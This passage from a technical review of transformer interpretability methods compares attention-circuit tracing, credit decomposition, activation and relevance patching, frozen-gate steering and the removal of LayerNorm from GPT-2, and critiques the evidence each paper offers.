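2. Compute the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$. Each singular vector is a direction in which the head reads its input, and each combination of an earlier component and a direction is a candidate "signal".
3. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight with integrated gradients.
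4. Remove the highest-ranked signals one at a time, recomputing the weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed signals are the head's explanation. The procedure then moves to the earlier heads that sent them and starts again.

Step 4 uses the true softmax, which affects the answer. Suppose a head chooses between two source tokens with scores of 4 and 2, which gives the preferred token a weight of 0.881. One signal contributes 2 to both scores, and another contributes 2 to the preferred token alone. Removing the shared signal leaves scores of 2 and 0 and the weight unchanged, while removing the other leaves scores of 2 and 2 and lowers the weight to 0.5. A method based only on the preferred token's score would rate the two signals as equally important. An earlier method, ACC, used a linear approximation of the softmax, to which Franco and colleagues attribute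 many superfluous components in its circuits.

ACC++ was tested on three tasks and three models. In indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" and should predict "Alice". A language model wrote short descriptions of signals based on the texts where each signal was strongest. The last column of the table gives the share of signals with a description that passed a statistical test against random texts.

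| Model | Edges per circuit, ACC | Edges per circuit, ACC++ | Signals with a confirmed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The smaller circuits still pass the attention-removal test, and they overlap well with circuits from slower methods that intervene on the model. Most signals use only one singular direction. The largest model has the lowest share of signals with a confirmed description. This suggests the method may work less well on much larger models, but three models from different families can't establish a trend.

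Tracing each prompt separately also revealed variation that an average circuit would hide. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit depended strongly on the order of the two names, while in Pythia it depended more on small changes in wording. When Franco and colleagues gave a model the task in four languages, it used many of the same heads in each, but the signals between those heads were often specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits.

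Unlike circuit tracing, ACC++ explains why heads attend where they do but not what happens inside each MLP, which it treats as one component that sends signals. Its removal test also applies to only one head's attention weight at a time, and a signal can be necessary for a head's attention yet have little effect on the model's answer.

### Tracing keys, queries and values with Unpack

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, use one recursive rule to divide credit through attention and MLPs. They write both components as $\phi(S)\,U$, where $S$ is a set of scores, $\phi$ turns the scores into weights, and $U$ contains the values that the weights multiply. $\phi$ is the softmax in attention and the activation function in an MLP, where the values are the neurons' output weights.

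The Unpack method starts with each component's contribution to the score of the predicted token. It divides that credit among the values, then among the earlier components that produced the scores in $S$, and repeats this until all credit has reached the token embeddings. For a GELU neuron, dividing the output $z\,\Phi(z)$ in proportion to the parts of $z$ gives each part times $\Phi(z)$, which is exactly the result of freezing the gate. For attention, the two methods differ because freezing assigns all credit to the values, while Unpack can also assign credit to the components that formed the keys and queries.

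The split of credit between keys, queries and values is a convention. Chen and colleagues give each a third. They also tried a version that follows only the keys, and combined each version with three ways of dividing the rest of the credit. On 100 sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, they counted how often "Alice" received the most credit in GPT-2 Small.

| Rule for dividing the rest of the credit | Keys only | Keys, queries and values |
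|---|---|---|
| By attention weight and neuron activation | 2% | 64% |
| As above, but by vector length inside MLPs | 1% | 51% |
| By how far each value points along the component's actual output | 21% | 97% |

Much of the difference in the right column comes from the start marker, which receives a lot of attention but adds little to the output. Leaving it out raises all three figures in that column to 98 or 99 percent. Even so, six defensible rules gave results from 1 to 97 percent on the same forward passes, and choosing between them required a task with a known answer.

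Giving "Alice" the most credit is also an easy test, because if the model copies the name, the credit naturally goes to the place where it appears. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at the wrong answer, "Bob". According to earlier work by Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 Small detects the repeated name at its second occurrence and then suppresses it. Under the best-performing rule, the first "Bob" received 22.2 percent of the positive credit for predicting "Bob" over "Alice", and the second only 7.3 percent. In control sentences with three different names, where no repeated name triggers the suppression, the third name received 23.9 percent of the credit for predicting itself.

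The same rule gave the first occurrence more credit than the second in all five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is a fairer test than the one on GPT-2, because Chen and colleagues chose the rule using GPT-2, although the task was the same.

They also checked Unpack against three connections between heads that Wang and colleagues had described. In one, heads that suppress the repeated name act on the queries of the heads that copy the answer. When they traced backward from the copying heads and considered only queries, a suppressing head had a median rank of 1. For the other two connections, the median ranks were between 1 and 3. But they had to specify in advance whether to look at keys, queries or values. When they ranked all components by total credit, MLPs and early heads had large scores because so many paths pass through them.

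Unpack also conserves credit only approximately. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum would produce enormous shares, so Chen and colleagues set a minimum size for the denominator. They describe the result as an account of what the model computed on one input, which doesn't show what the model would compute if that input changed.

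## Tests by removal, patching and steering

With the gates held constant, the contributions add up exactly to the transformer's output for one prompt, but only experiments can show how well they predict the effect of deleting a token or changing activations partway through the network.

### Removing a token

With an exact decomposition, anyone can subtract a token's contribution from the output without running the network again. In the two-token toy network, the inputs 1 and 2 contribute 0.236 and 7.447 to an output of 7.683. The table compares subtracting the first token's contribution with two real removals of that token.

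| Way of removing the first token | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract its contribution | 7.447 | −0.236 |
| Set its embedding to zero and run the network again | 7.854 | +0.171 |
| Delete it and run the network again | 7.928 | +0.245 |

The output rises in both real removals, again because attention moves to the second token, so the contribution has the wrong sign as a prediction of the change. The second token's contribution of 7.45 is a better prediction, since setting that embedding to zero lowers the output by 6.87.

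Deletion tests mostly check the ranking of the tokens. Researchers delete the tokens with the highest shares and measure how much the prediction changes, counting a larger change as a sign of better shares. They first did this with pixels in image classifiers and later with words, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. The frozen-gate contributions in the toy network would pass such a test because they rank the second token first, even though one sign is wrong. Deleting words also leaves ungrammatical sentences, such as "The out of Marin is the", which may cause some of the change in the prediction.

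### Decompositions from 2020 to 2023

Researchers first used attention weights alone to measure which tokens matter. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) objects that this ignores the vector the weight multiplies, and proposes using the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha f(x)\|$, where $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $f(x)$ the transformed input. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 then scores 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 5 scores 1. Like a frozen-gate map, this measure treats the attention weight as a fixed number, but it covers only the attention layer.

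A vector's length also has no sign. If three tokens add $(3, 0)$, $(-3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to the output, the first two score highest, even though they cancel and the output equals the third. Carrying the vectors through the MLPs and the final scoring step, with the gates frozen, gives each token a signed number for one prediction instead of a length.

In *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to transformers with ReLU activations. ReLU needs no freezing, so only the attention weights and the normalization denominators must be frozen to get a linear description of such a model. They evaluated their explanations on sentiment classification and machine translation, and they call the efficiency and fidelity "competitive", which is a weaker claim than saying the method outperformed the others.

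Ali and colleagues compared their shares with attention-based scores and with the ordinary gradient times the input, and found their own method best. Two related methods, ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP, also each did best in their own developers' tests. Arras and colleagues point out that nobody had compared ALTI-Logit with the others directly.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues used a task in which grammar determines the answer. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", so a good explanation of why the model prefers "are" to "is" should attribute much of that preference to "keys". They took about 29,000 real sentences and used a parser to identify the subject of each verb. For every sentence a model got right, they divided the difference between the scores of the two verb forms among the input tokens.

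They compared five methods:

- LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) in Ali and colleagues' version freezes attention weights and normalization denominators, and passes the whole credit of an activation function's output to its input. This is the closest of the five to Golden's map.
- ALTI-Logit also freezes attention weights and denominators, but assigns the output of each MLP to the MLP itself instead of tracing it back to the tokens.
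- AttnLRP divides the credit for a product equally between the attention weight and the value, so the queries and keys also receive some.
- "Gradient" takes the size of the ordinary gradient at each token.
- "Gradient times input" multiplies the ordinary gradient by the token's embedding, which is the reconstruction that fails when the gates are free.

The table gives the share of sentences in which the true subject was among the two tokens with the highest scores.

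| Method | Attention weights | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Frozen | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP | Frozen | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | Free | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient | Free | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | Free | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

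Gradient times input does about as well as random scores on GPT-2 and only somewhat better on Llama, so freezing some of the gates helps. It is less clear whether to freeze the attention weights. Methods that freeze them do better on GPT-2, but AttnLRP, which doesn't, finds the subject much more often on both Llama models. Arras and colleagues say they don't yet understand why. One reason could be that Llama's MLPs multiply two functions of the input, unlike GPT-2's. But this can't be the whole explanation, because AttnLRP also beat LRP on BERT, an older model with plain GELU layers.

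A more complete decomposition wasn't always better either. ALTI-Logit stops at the MLPs but still beat LRP on GPT-2. On Llama 3.2 1B, it attributed much of the output to the start marker, the token whose matrix has the largest singular values in Golden's plots.

Arras and colleagues computed most of the shares in double precision but used a 16-bit format for Llama 3.2 3B. They found that precision hardly affected how often the shares identified the subject, whether the shares were correct to 14 digits or to three.

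They also tried a measure under which the subject should get a positive share and every other token a zero or negative share. Gradient times input scored highest, at about 0.5, which is chance level, and the decomposition methods did worse. The sign of a share evidently doesn't separate relevant words from irrelevant ones.

The benchmark can contain errors. The ALTI-Logit paper built a similar one but used the first subject in each sentence, which may belong to another verb. It reported a mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the subject's rank) of about 0.60 on GPT-2 Small. Arras and colleagues got 0.81 with the correct subjects.

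### Activation patching

Deleting words tests only the input, so researchers use activation patching to find out which internal parts of a model matter. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes it as overwriting one component's activation, running the model forward from there, and comparing the new output with the old one.

A component's value can be replaced with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on a different prompt. Some researchers prefer the last option, arguing that zeros and averages push the network into states that no real text would produce. The same concern applies to frozen-gate contributions, which compare a token with a zero embedding that no word has.

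Take the Alice and Bob task again, with the prompt "Then, Bob and Alice went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". The second prompt swaps the two names. As the measure of behavior $\mathcal{L}$, take the score for "Alice" minus the score for "Bob". Suppose it is 3 on the original prompt, and that copying the output of one MLP from the second prompt lowers it to 1. The effect of that MLP is then −2. In general, the effect of a component $n$ is

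$$c(n) = \text{average over prompt pairs}\;\big[\,\mathcal{L}(\text{original, with } n \text{ patched}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{original})\,\big].$$

Every component needs its own run. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so patching the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer and position of a 15-token prompt takes 540 runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

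$$\hat{c}(n) = \text{average over prompt pairs}\;\big[\,(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}})\cdot g_n\,\big],$$

where $g_n$ is the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the component's activation. The formula treats the rest of the network as linear. The estimate therefore depends on which linear description supplies $g_n$, and frozen gates offer an alternative to the ordinary gradient.

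### Relevance patching

In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) made this substitution and called the result relevance patching. They keep the formula but compute $g_n$ with rules from LRP. Like Golden's code, these rules treat some factors as constants in the backward pass and leave the forward pass unchanged, but the two methods freeze different things.

| Part of the network | RelP | Golden's map |
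|---|---|---|
| Normalization denominators | Frozen | Frozen |
| Gates inside GELU and Swish | Frozen | Frozen |
| Product in a gated MLP | Half the gradient to each factor | Activation output frozen, all credit to the linear factor |
| Attention weights | Free to change | Frozen |

Jafari and colleagues list a rule for freezing the attention weights but did not use it in their experiments. Their results therefore concern the first three rows and are not evidence for freezing attention.

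RelP was tested on 100 prompt pairs of the Alice and Bob kind in eight models. For each model, the table gives the correlation between the estimated effects and the true effects from activation patching. In each cell, the first number is for attribution patching with the ordinary gradient and the second is for RelP, both rounded to two decimals.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
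|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
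| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where both correlations were at least 0.96. The gains were largest for MLP outputs, where the ordinary gradient's estimates for GPT-2 Large were practically unrelated to the true effects. The gains for attention outputs were mostly small because the ordinary gradient already did well. Jafari and colleagues suggest that analyzing the gradients in attention more closely, and choosing the rules for it more carefully, could help.

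The correlation would be 1 even if every estimate were ten times the true effect, so the table shows whether RelP finds the right components but not whether it predicts the size of their effects. The test is also limited to prompts that follow three templates.

In each of the three families with more than one size, RelP's correlation for the residual stream falls as the model grows, from 0.97 to 0.85 in GPT-2, from 0.90 to 0.87 in Pythia and from 0.92 to 0.55 in Qwen2. Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the study, has the lowest correlation in every column, and it is small by current standards. The models in this comparison and in Arras and colleagues' all date from 2024 or earlier, so neither includes the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models that Golden analyzed.

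### Circuits found with RelP

In a second experiment, Jafari and colleagues used RelP to pick out features instead of whole layers. They looked for the features in Pythia-70M that determine whether a verb is singular or plural, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The features came from existing sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few interpretable features from a large set.

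They built each circuit from 300 sentences and tested it on 100 others. The test replaces everything outside the circuit $C$ with its average value and measures how much of the model's behavior survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(C) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)}{\mathcal{L}(M) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component set to its average. If the full model scores 4, the averaged model 0 and the circuit 3, the faithfulness is 0.75. As in earlier work, about 100 features accounted for most of the behavior, while it took about 1,500 individual neurons to explain half of it.

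RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, but took one backward pass to find instead of ten steps. Integrated gradients is a harder baseline than the ordinary gradient because it was designed to handle large changes. The autoencoders don't reproduce the activations exactly, and removing the leftover errors in the residual stream badly damaged the model's performance, so part of the behavior depends on something the features don't describe.

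Gradient-based approximations of patching don't work for every task. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies why language models make mistakes with balanced parentheses, first tried edge attribution patching and similar approximations. These didn't produce reasonably faithful circuits, so it patched the attention heads one at a time instead, and kept all the MLPs in the circuit to save computation. It is unknown whether RelP would have succeeded on this task.

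### Why a frozen gate can predict a large change

Ignoring how the gates change can improve predictions of patching's effects, even though the ordinary gradient, which includes the gates' response, is the best linear prediction for a tiny change. Patching makes large changes, for which the gradient can be inaccurate.

For Swish at $z = 2$, the ordinary slope is 1.091 and the frozen gate is 0.881. The table compares the predictions made with each when a patch replaces $z$ with a new value.

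| New value of $z$ | True change in output | Predicted with the frozen gate | Predicted with the ordinary slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | +0.109 | +0.088 | +0.109 |
| 0 | −1.762 | −1.762 | −2.182 |
| −2 | −2.000 | −3.523 | −4.363 |

For the small step the ordinary slope is right and the frozen gate is off by a fifth. For the step to zero the frozen gate is exact. An activation function with $\phi(0) = 0$ has the gate

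$$\frac{\phi(z)}{z} = \frac{\phi(z) - \phi(0)}{z - 0},$$

which is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point. So the frozen gate already measures a large change, namely the one from zero. For the step to −2 both predictions are much too large, but the frozen gate is closer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses RelP to find circuits, states its rule for activation functions under the same condition, $\phi(0) = 0$.

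Normalization works differently. RMSNorm turns the vector $(3, 4)$ into $(0.849, 1.131)$. Patching the vector to $(4, 3)$ keeps its length the same, so the denominator stays at 3.54 and the output changes by $(0.283, -0.283)$. Freezing the denominator predicts exactly this change. The ordinary Jacobian predicts $(0.317, -0.238)$ because it is a linear approximation at the starting point, while the true output moves along a circle.

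If the patch instead doubles the vector to $(6, 8)$, the output doesn't change at all. The ordinary Jacobian correctly predicts zero, and the frozen one predicts that the output doubles. Freezing the denominator is therefore a good approximation when patches rotate the residual stream without changing its length much. Swapping two names in a sentence plausibly does that, since everything else in the prompt stays the same. This would explain the gains in the residual stream, but confirming it would require measuring the lengths before and after patching. (In a model retrained without LayerNorm, the problem wouldn't arise.)

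Jafari and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that attributes the ordinary gradient's failures to the large activations in the residual stream together with LayerNorm. The analysis also points to the first MLP of GPT-2 Small, which works like an extension of the embedding and for which linear approximations can be unstable. Jafari and colleagues add that gradients generally become noisier in deep networks. Depth alone doesn't explain the pattern, because for MLP outputs the ordinary gradient did worse in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small than in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium.

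In gated MLPs, the predicted effect of a patch depends heavily on the rule for dividing credit. Consider again the SwiGLU unit with gate input 1, linear input 2 and output 1.46, and suppose a patch changes only the gate input, from 1 to −1. The output falls by 2.00. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 3.71 and RelP's half rule a fall of 1.46. Golden's map predicts no change, because its choice of frozen factor assigns nothing to the gate input. RelP's high correlations for Qwen2-0.5B and Gemma2-2B therefore can't be assumed to hold for Golden's map without a new test.

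The result also depends on which run supplies the gates. Jafari and colleagues freeze them on the original prompt and patch in activations from the altered one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* freezes them on the altered prompt and patches in activations from the original. In the Swish example, the true difference between $z = 2$ and $z = -2$ is 2.00 in either direction. Freezing the gate at its value for $z = 2$ gives 3.52, while freezing it at its value for $z = -2$, which is 0.119, gives 0.48. A neuron that is nearly off on the prompt where the gates are frozen will therefore look unimportant, even if it is fully on for the other prompt.

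A map with frozen attention weights also cannot capture the change when a head attends to "Alice" on one prompt and "Bob" on the other. Ameisen and colleagues avoided this problem in their perturbation checks of attribution graphs by freezing the attention weights in the real model as well.

### Golden's steering trial

Golden's only intervention takes a matrix from one prompt and uses it on another. In ordinary steering, researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activations partway through the network, which pushes its text toward a topic. Golden adds the output of a frozen-gate map instead. He computes the map from the input embeddings to the output of layer $L$ for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model continues with "Bridge". He then applies it to the embeddings of an unrelated phrase and mixes the result with that phrase's own activation:

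$$f_L(x) = \lambda\, f_L(x_{\text{new}}) + (1 - \lambda)\, J^+_L(x_{\text{steer}})\, x_{\text{new}} .$$

The remaining layers process the mixture as usual. With $\lambda = 1$ the model runs normally, and with $\lambda = 0$ only the output of the steering map reaches the later layers. The model needs to compute the map only once for each steering phrase. (In the text, Golden describes the steering term as the part scaled by $\lambda$, whereas the equation scales it by $1 - \lambda$.)

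He calls the results pilot results and gives one example for each of three models, which the May version identifies as instruction-tuned.

| Model | Layer, as listed | Prompt | Unsteered text | Steered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 of 36 | A trip to Arizona "to see the" | The Grand Canyon, a long trek | The Grand Canyon, and a hike on the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" |
| Qwen 3 8B | 24 of 36 | "Here is a painting of the" | The same scene as in a previous question | The Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco |
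| Gemma 3 12B | 33 of 48 | A trip to New York "to see the" | The memorial and museum | A Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge" |

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so the 36 in its row is wrong. It may have come from the row for Qwen 3 8B, which has 36 layers. The total of 48 for Gemma 3 12B is correct.

The bridge appears in all three texts, in a form so odd that the intervention must have caused it. Llama seems to have been about to name the Bright Angel Trail, a real path in the Grand Canyon, when the steering changed its output. In the Llama and Gemma texts, the bridge appears only after several other words. This suggests that the steering continued throughout generation, but the paper's main text describes decoding only the next token.

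The equation also doesn't specify how to match the tokens of the two phrases. If each word is one token, the map for Qwen has three matrices, one per token of "The Golden Gate", while "Here is a painting of the" has six embeddings. Matching from the start would apply the matrix for "Golden" to the embedding of "is", while matching from the end would apply it to "of". The steering term depends on this choice, but Golden's main text mentions neither the matching nor the value of $\lambda$.

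In Llama and Gemma, every prompt begins with the same start marker. If the positions line up from the beginning, the start marker's matrix multiplies the same embedding as in the original phrase and returns the same vector. That part of the steering term is then a fixed piece of the activation for "The Golden Gate", whatever the new prompt is. For the other tokens, if one direction dominates the matrix, the term is close to

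$$s_1\,(v_1 \cdot x_{\text{new}})\,u_1 ,$$

which is again a fixed vector $u_1$ multiplied by a number that depends on the new word. For a word with a negative $v_1 \cdot x_{\text{new}}$, the term would push the model away from the bridge.

So the trial may amount to ordinary steering with a vector. It lacks a simple baseline: since the map reproduces the activation for its own phrase, the experimenter could add $f_L(x_{\text{steer}})$ itself in the same proportion and see whether the texts mention the bridge as often. Another good control would be the rank-one matrix that reproduces the activation without using any of the model's weights, because it writes a multiple of that activation for any new input. If these controls steer equally well, the success of the frozen-gate map shows only that its output contains the direction for "Golden Gate Bridge", which already follows from the exact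 reconstruction.

Golden goes further and writes that the operator's success validates that the detached Jacobian "captures actual semantic representations". Three chosen examples can't support that. He would need to test many prompts and steering phrases, count how often the topic appears, and measure how much steering degrades the text. The last is needed because "Bridge Bridge" suggests that the steering was too strong at least once.

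### Simulated genes

Golden and colleagues' simulation of genetic traits remains the clearest success in recovering known effects. Their bias-free ReLU networks need no frozen gates. They report recovering interactions between pairs of genes "with high fidelity" across various genetic architectures and amounts of environmental noise, although their overview gives no error figures.

Averaging the ordinary Jacobian over many inputs can recover such effects. For example, suppose a trait equals $2g_1 + 3g_2 + g_1 g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are each 1 if a gene is present and 0 if it is absent, with equal probability. The derivative with respect to $g_1$ is $2 + g_2$, which is 2 when the second gene is absent and 3 when it is present. The average of these values, 2.5, is the average effect of adding the first gene, and their difference, 1, is the interaction between the genes.

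Suppose a network computes the product by using $g_1$ as a gate on $g_2$, and that gate is frozen. The coefficient of $g_1$ is then always 2, so its average across inputs misses part of the gene's effect. The coefficient of $g_2$ is $3 + g_1$, which rises from 3 to 4 when $g_1$ is present. Comparing frozen-gate maps across inputs can reveal an interaction that no single map contains, but only through the coefficient of the gated input. To recover the effect of the gate itself, a researcher would have to work out which input controls it.

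Golden and colleagues also trained a similar network to place cells on a two-dimensional map by gene activity. The Jacobian for each cell gives the exact contribution of every gene to the cell's position, and averaging over the cells of one type identifies the genes that make those cells cluster together. This application has no simulated ground truth for comparison. The team hopes to extend the approach to protein language models, but those that are transformers would need their gates frozen.

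## Models retrained so that the linear description holds better

Researchers can retrain a transformer so that a gate really is constant, or replace the gate with something easier to analyze. This tests the assumption that the gate can be treated as constant. If a method that relies on this assumption becomes more accurate once the gate is gone, the gate caused some of its errors. Any ability the model loses probably depended on the gate varying.

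### A constant in place of the LayerNorm denominator

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, which range from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In each LayerNorm they replaced the standard deviation with a single number $\bar\sigma$, the average over all tokens in a batch of training text:

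$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} + b .$$

$\bar\sigma$ is the same for every position and prompt, unlike the denominators in a frozen-gate map, so the step is affine for all inputs. But the altered network no longer computes the same function as GPT-2, and it needs some fine-tuning (further training) to recover.

Replacing all the denominators at once ruined the model beyond recovery. Baroni and colleagues therefore replaced them one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a public collection of web text. They started with the LayerNorms in front of the MLPs, continued with those that feed the queries and keys, then those that feed the values, and finished with the one before the unembedding. In GPT-2 Small this took 37 replacements between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run, with about 524,000 tokens per step. An additional penalty

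$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda \cdot \text{average}\big[(\sigma_{\text{token}} - \hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

pushed the standard deviations at the final LayerNorm toward a common value $\hat\sigma$, so that a constant would fit them better. An early version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models. Stefan Heimersheim's *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) had already done this for GPT-2 Small with 500 million tokens, about three times as many.

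The table gives the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. The control models had the same number of fine-tuning steps but kept LayerNorm. The second dataset is The Pile, a more varied collection, excluding sequences that contain tokens never found in OpenWebText.

| Model | OpenWebText, control | OpenWebText, no LayerNorm | Filtered Pile, control | Filtered Pile, no LayerNorm |
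|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

For GPT-2 XL on OpenWebText, the difference of 0.025 means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token is about 2.5 percent lower. For GPT-2 Small it is 6.5 percent lower. The control is the fair comparison because fine-tuning on OpenWebText improves performance on that text by itself. This is the only reason all four models without LayerNorm do better there than the original GPT-2 models. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap with the control.

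On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. Three of 10,000 sequences caused the high average. They contained combinations of tabs, control characters or line breaks that were absent from the fine-tuning text, and the loss on individual tokens reached 5 million. This probably happened because LayerNorm shrinks unusually long residual vectors, whereas a constant denominator does not adjust for their length.

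In the 2025 abstract, Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they claim only that it is not essential at inference in the models they tested. Their conference slides list removing LayerNorm from models beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question.

### Direct logit attribution

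Direct logit attribution estimates how much one component, such as an attention head, adds directly to a token's logit, or next-token score. It divides the vector $c$ that the component wrote to the residual stream by the final normalization's denominator, as recorded in the normal run, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. A frozen-gate map also uses the recorded denominator for the final normalization.

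The true direct effect requires subtracting $c$ from the final residual vector $r$ and normalizing again. Leaving out the centering and the learned gain, the two quantities are

$$\text{DLA}(c) = W_U\,\frac{c}{\sigma(r)}, \qquad \text{DE}(c) = W_U\left[\frac{r}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{r - c}{\sigma(r-c)}\right].$$

Suppose the final vector is $(3, 4)$, which RMSNorm rescales to $(0.849, 1.131)$, and one head wrote $(3, 0)$. With the denominator frozen, the head contributes $(0.849, 0)$. Removing the head leaves $(0, 4)$, which RMSNorm rescales to $(0, 1.414)$, so the head's true effect is $(0.849, -0.283)$. The head wrote nothing to the second entry but lowered it by making the denominator larger. If the denominator is instead a constant $k$, any component that wrote $c$ to the final vector $r$ has a true effect of $r/k - (r-c)/k = c/k$, which equals its contribution with the denominator frozen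 on any prompt.

Baroni and colleagues computed both for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences. In the original model, the average difference was 49 percent of the average size of the true effect, with a confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent. It was 58 percent in the control and zero in the model without LayerNorm. The zero follows from the algebra, like the match in Golden's reconstruction, but the 49 percent is an empirical result. It shows how poorly a frozen denominator predicts the effect of a removal in an ordinary model, even when normalization is the only nonlinear step between the head and the scores.

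Exactness here covers only the direct effect. Later layers also read what the head wrote, and their attention weights and MLPs still respond nonlinearly.

### Attribution patching did not improve

Researchers had suspected that normalization caused much of the error in attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation to activation patching, because the ordinary Jacobian of a normalization step is zero along the vector being normalized. If normalization were the main cause, removing LayerNorm should have improved the estimates.

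Baroni and colleagues tested whether attribution patching is more accurate without LayerNorm. Using 480 prompts of the Alice and Bob kind, they patched the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching does especially badly, and summed the absolute errors over token positions. Averaged over layers, the error was 0.026 larger without LayerNorm than in the control, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers. In a forum post with the same title as their paper, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they conclude that the softmax, the MLPs and other nonlinearities must be the main limit on attribution patching's accuracy.

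RelP gave better estimates for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, but Jafari and colleagues froze the denominators and the activation gates together, so their experiment could not show which change mattered. Removing the denominators alone brought no improvement, so the activation gates are the more likely source of the gain.

This evidence is indirect, because fine-tuning produced a different network whose other nonlinearities may have taken over some of LayerNorm's functions. Also, one team measured the size of the errors, while the other measured the correlation with the true effects. Applying RelP's rules one at a time to the original GPT-2 would give a clearer answer. Normalization clearly causes the errors of direct logit attribution, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it causes most of the errors of attribution patching.

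### Confidence neurons

Some neurons in the last MLP have large output weights but almost no effect on which token scores highest. They write to directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. This makes the residual vector longer, which raises the denominator of the final normalization and shrinks all the scores by the same factor. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. A neuron that doubles the denominator halves both scores, and the probability falls to 0.73. Researchers call these confidence neurons or entropy neurons, because entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are.

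Baroni and colleagues identified the same top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing LayerNorm. In the original model, replacing the activation of each of the three with its average over a dataset lowered the entropy by more than 3 percent in total but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. In the model without LayerNorm, neither the entropy nor the loss changed.

Confidence neurons act only through a gate, the denominator of the final LayerNorm. In the ordinary model, they make predictions less confident by changing this denominator. The linear description holds the denominator constant, so each neuron appears to change every score by about the same small amount, which has no effect on the probabilities. This is correct for the model retrained without LayerNorm, where the neurons do nothing because retraining disabled the mechanism that the description omits.

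The neurons also kept their large weights after losing their function, so someone who looked only at the MLP's weights would still identify these neurons as important.

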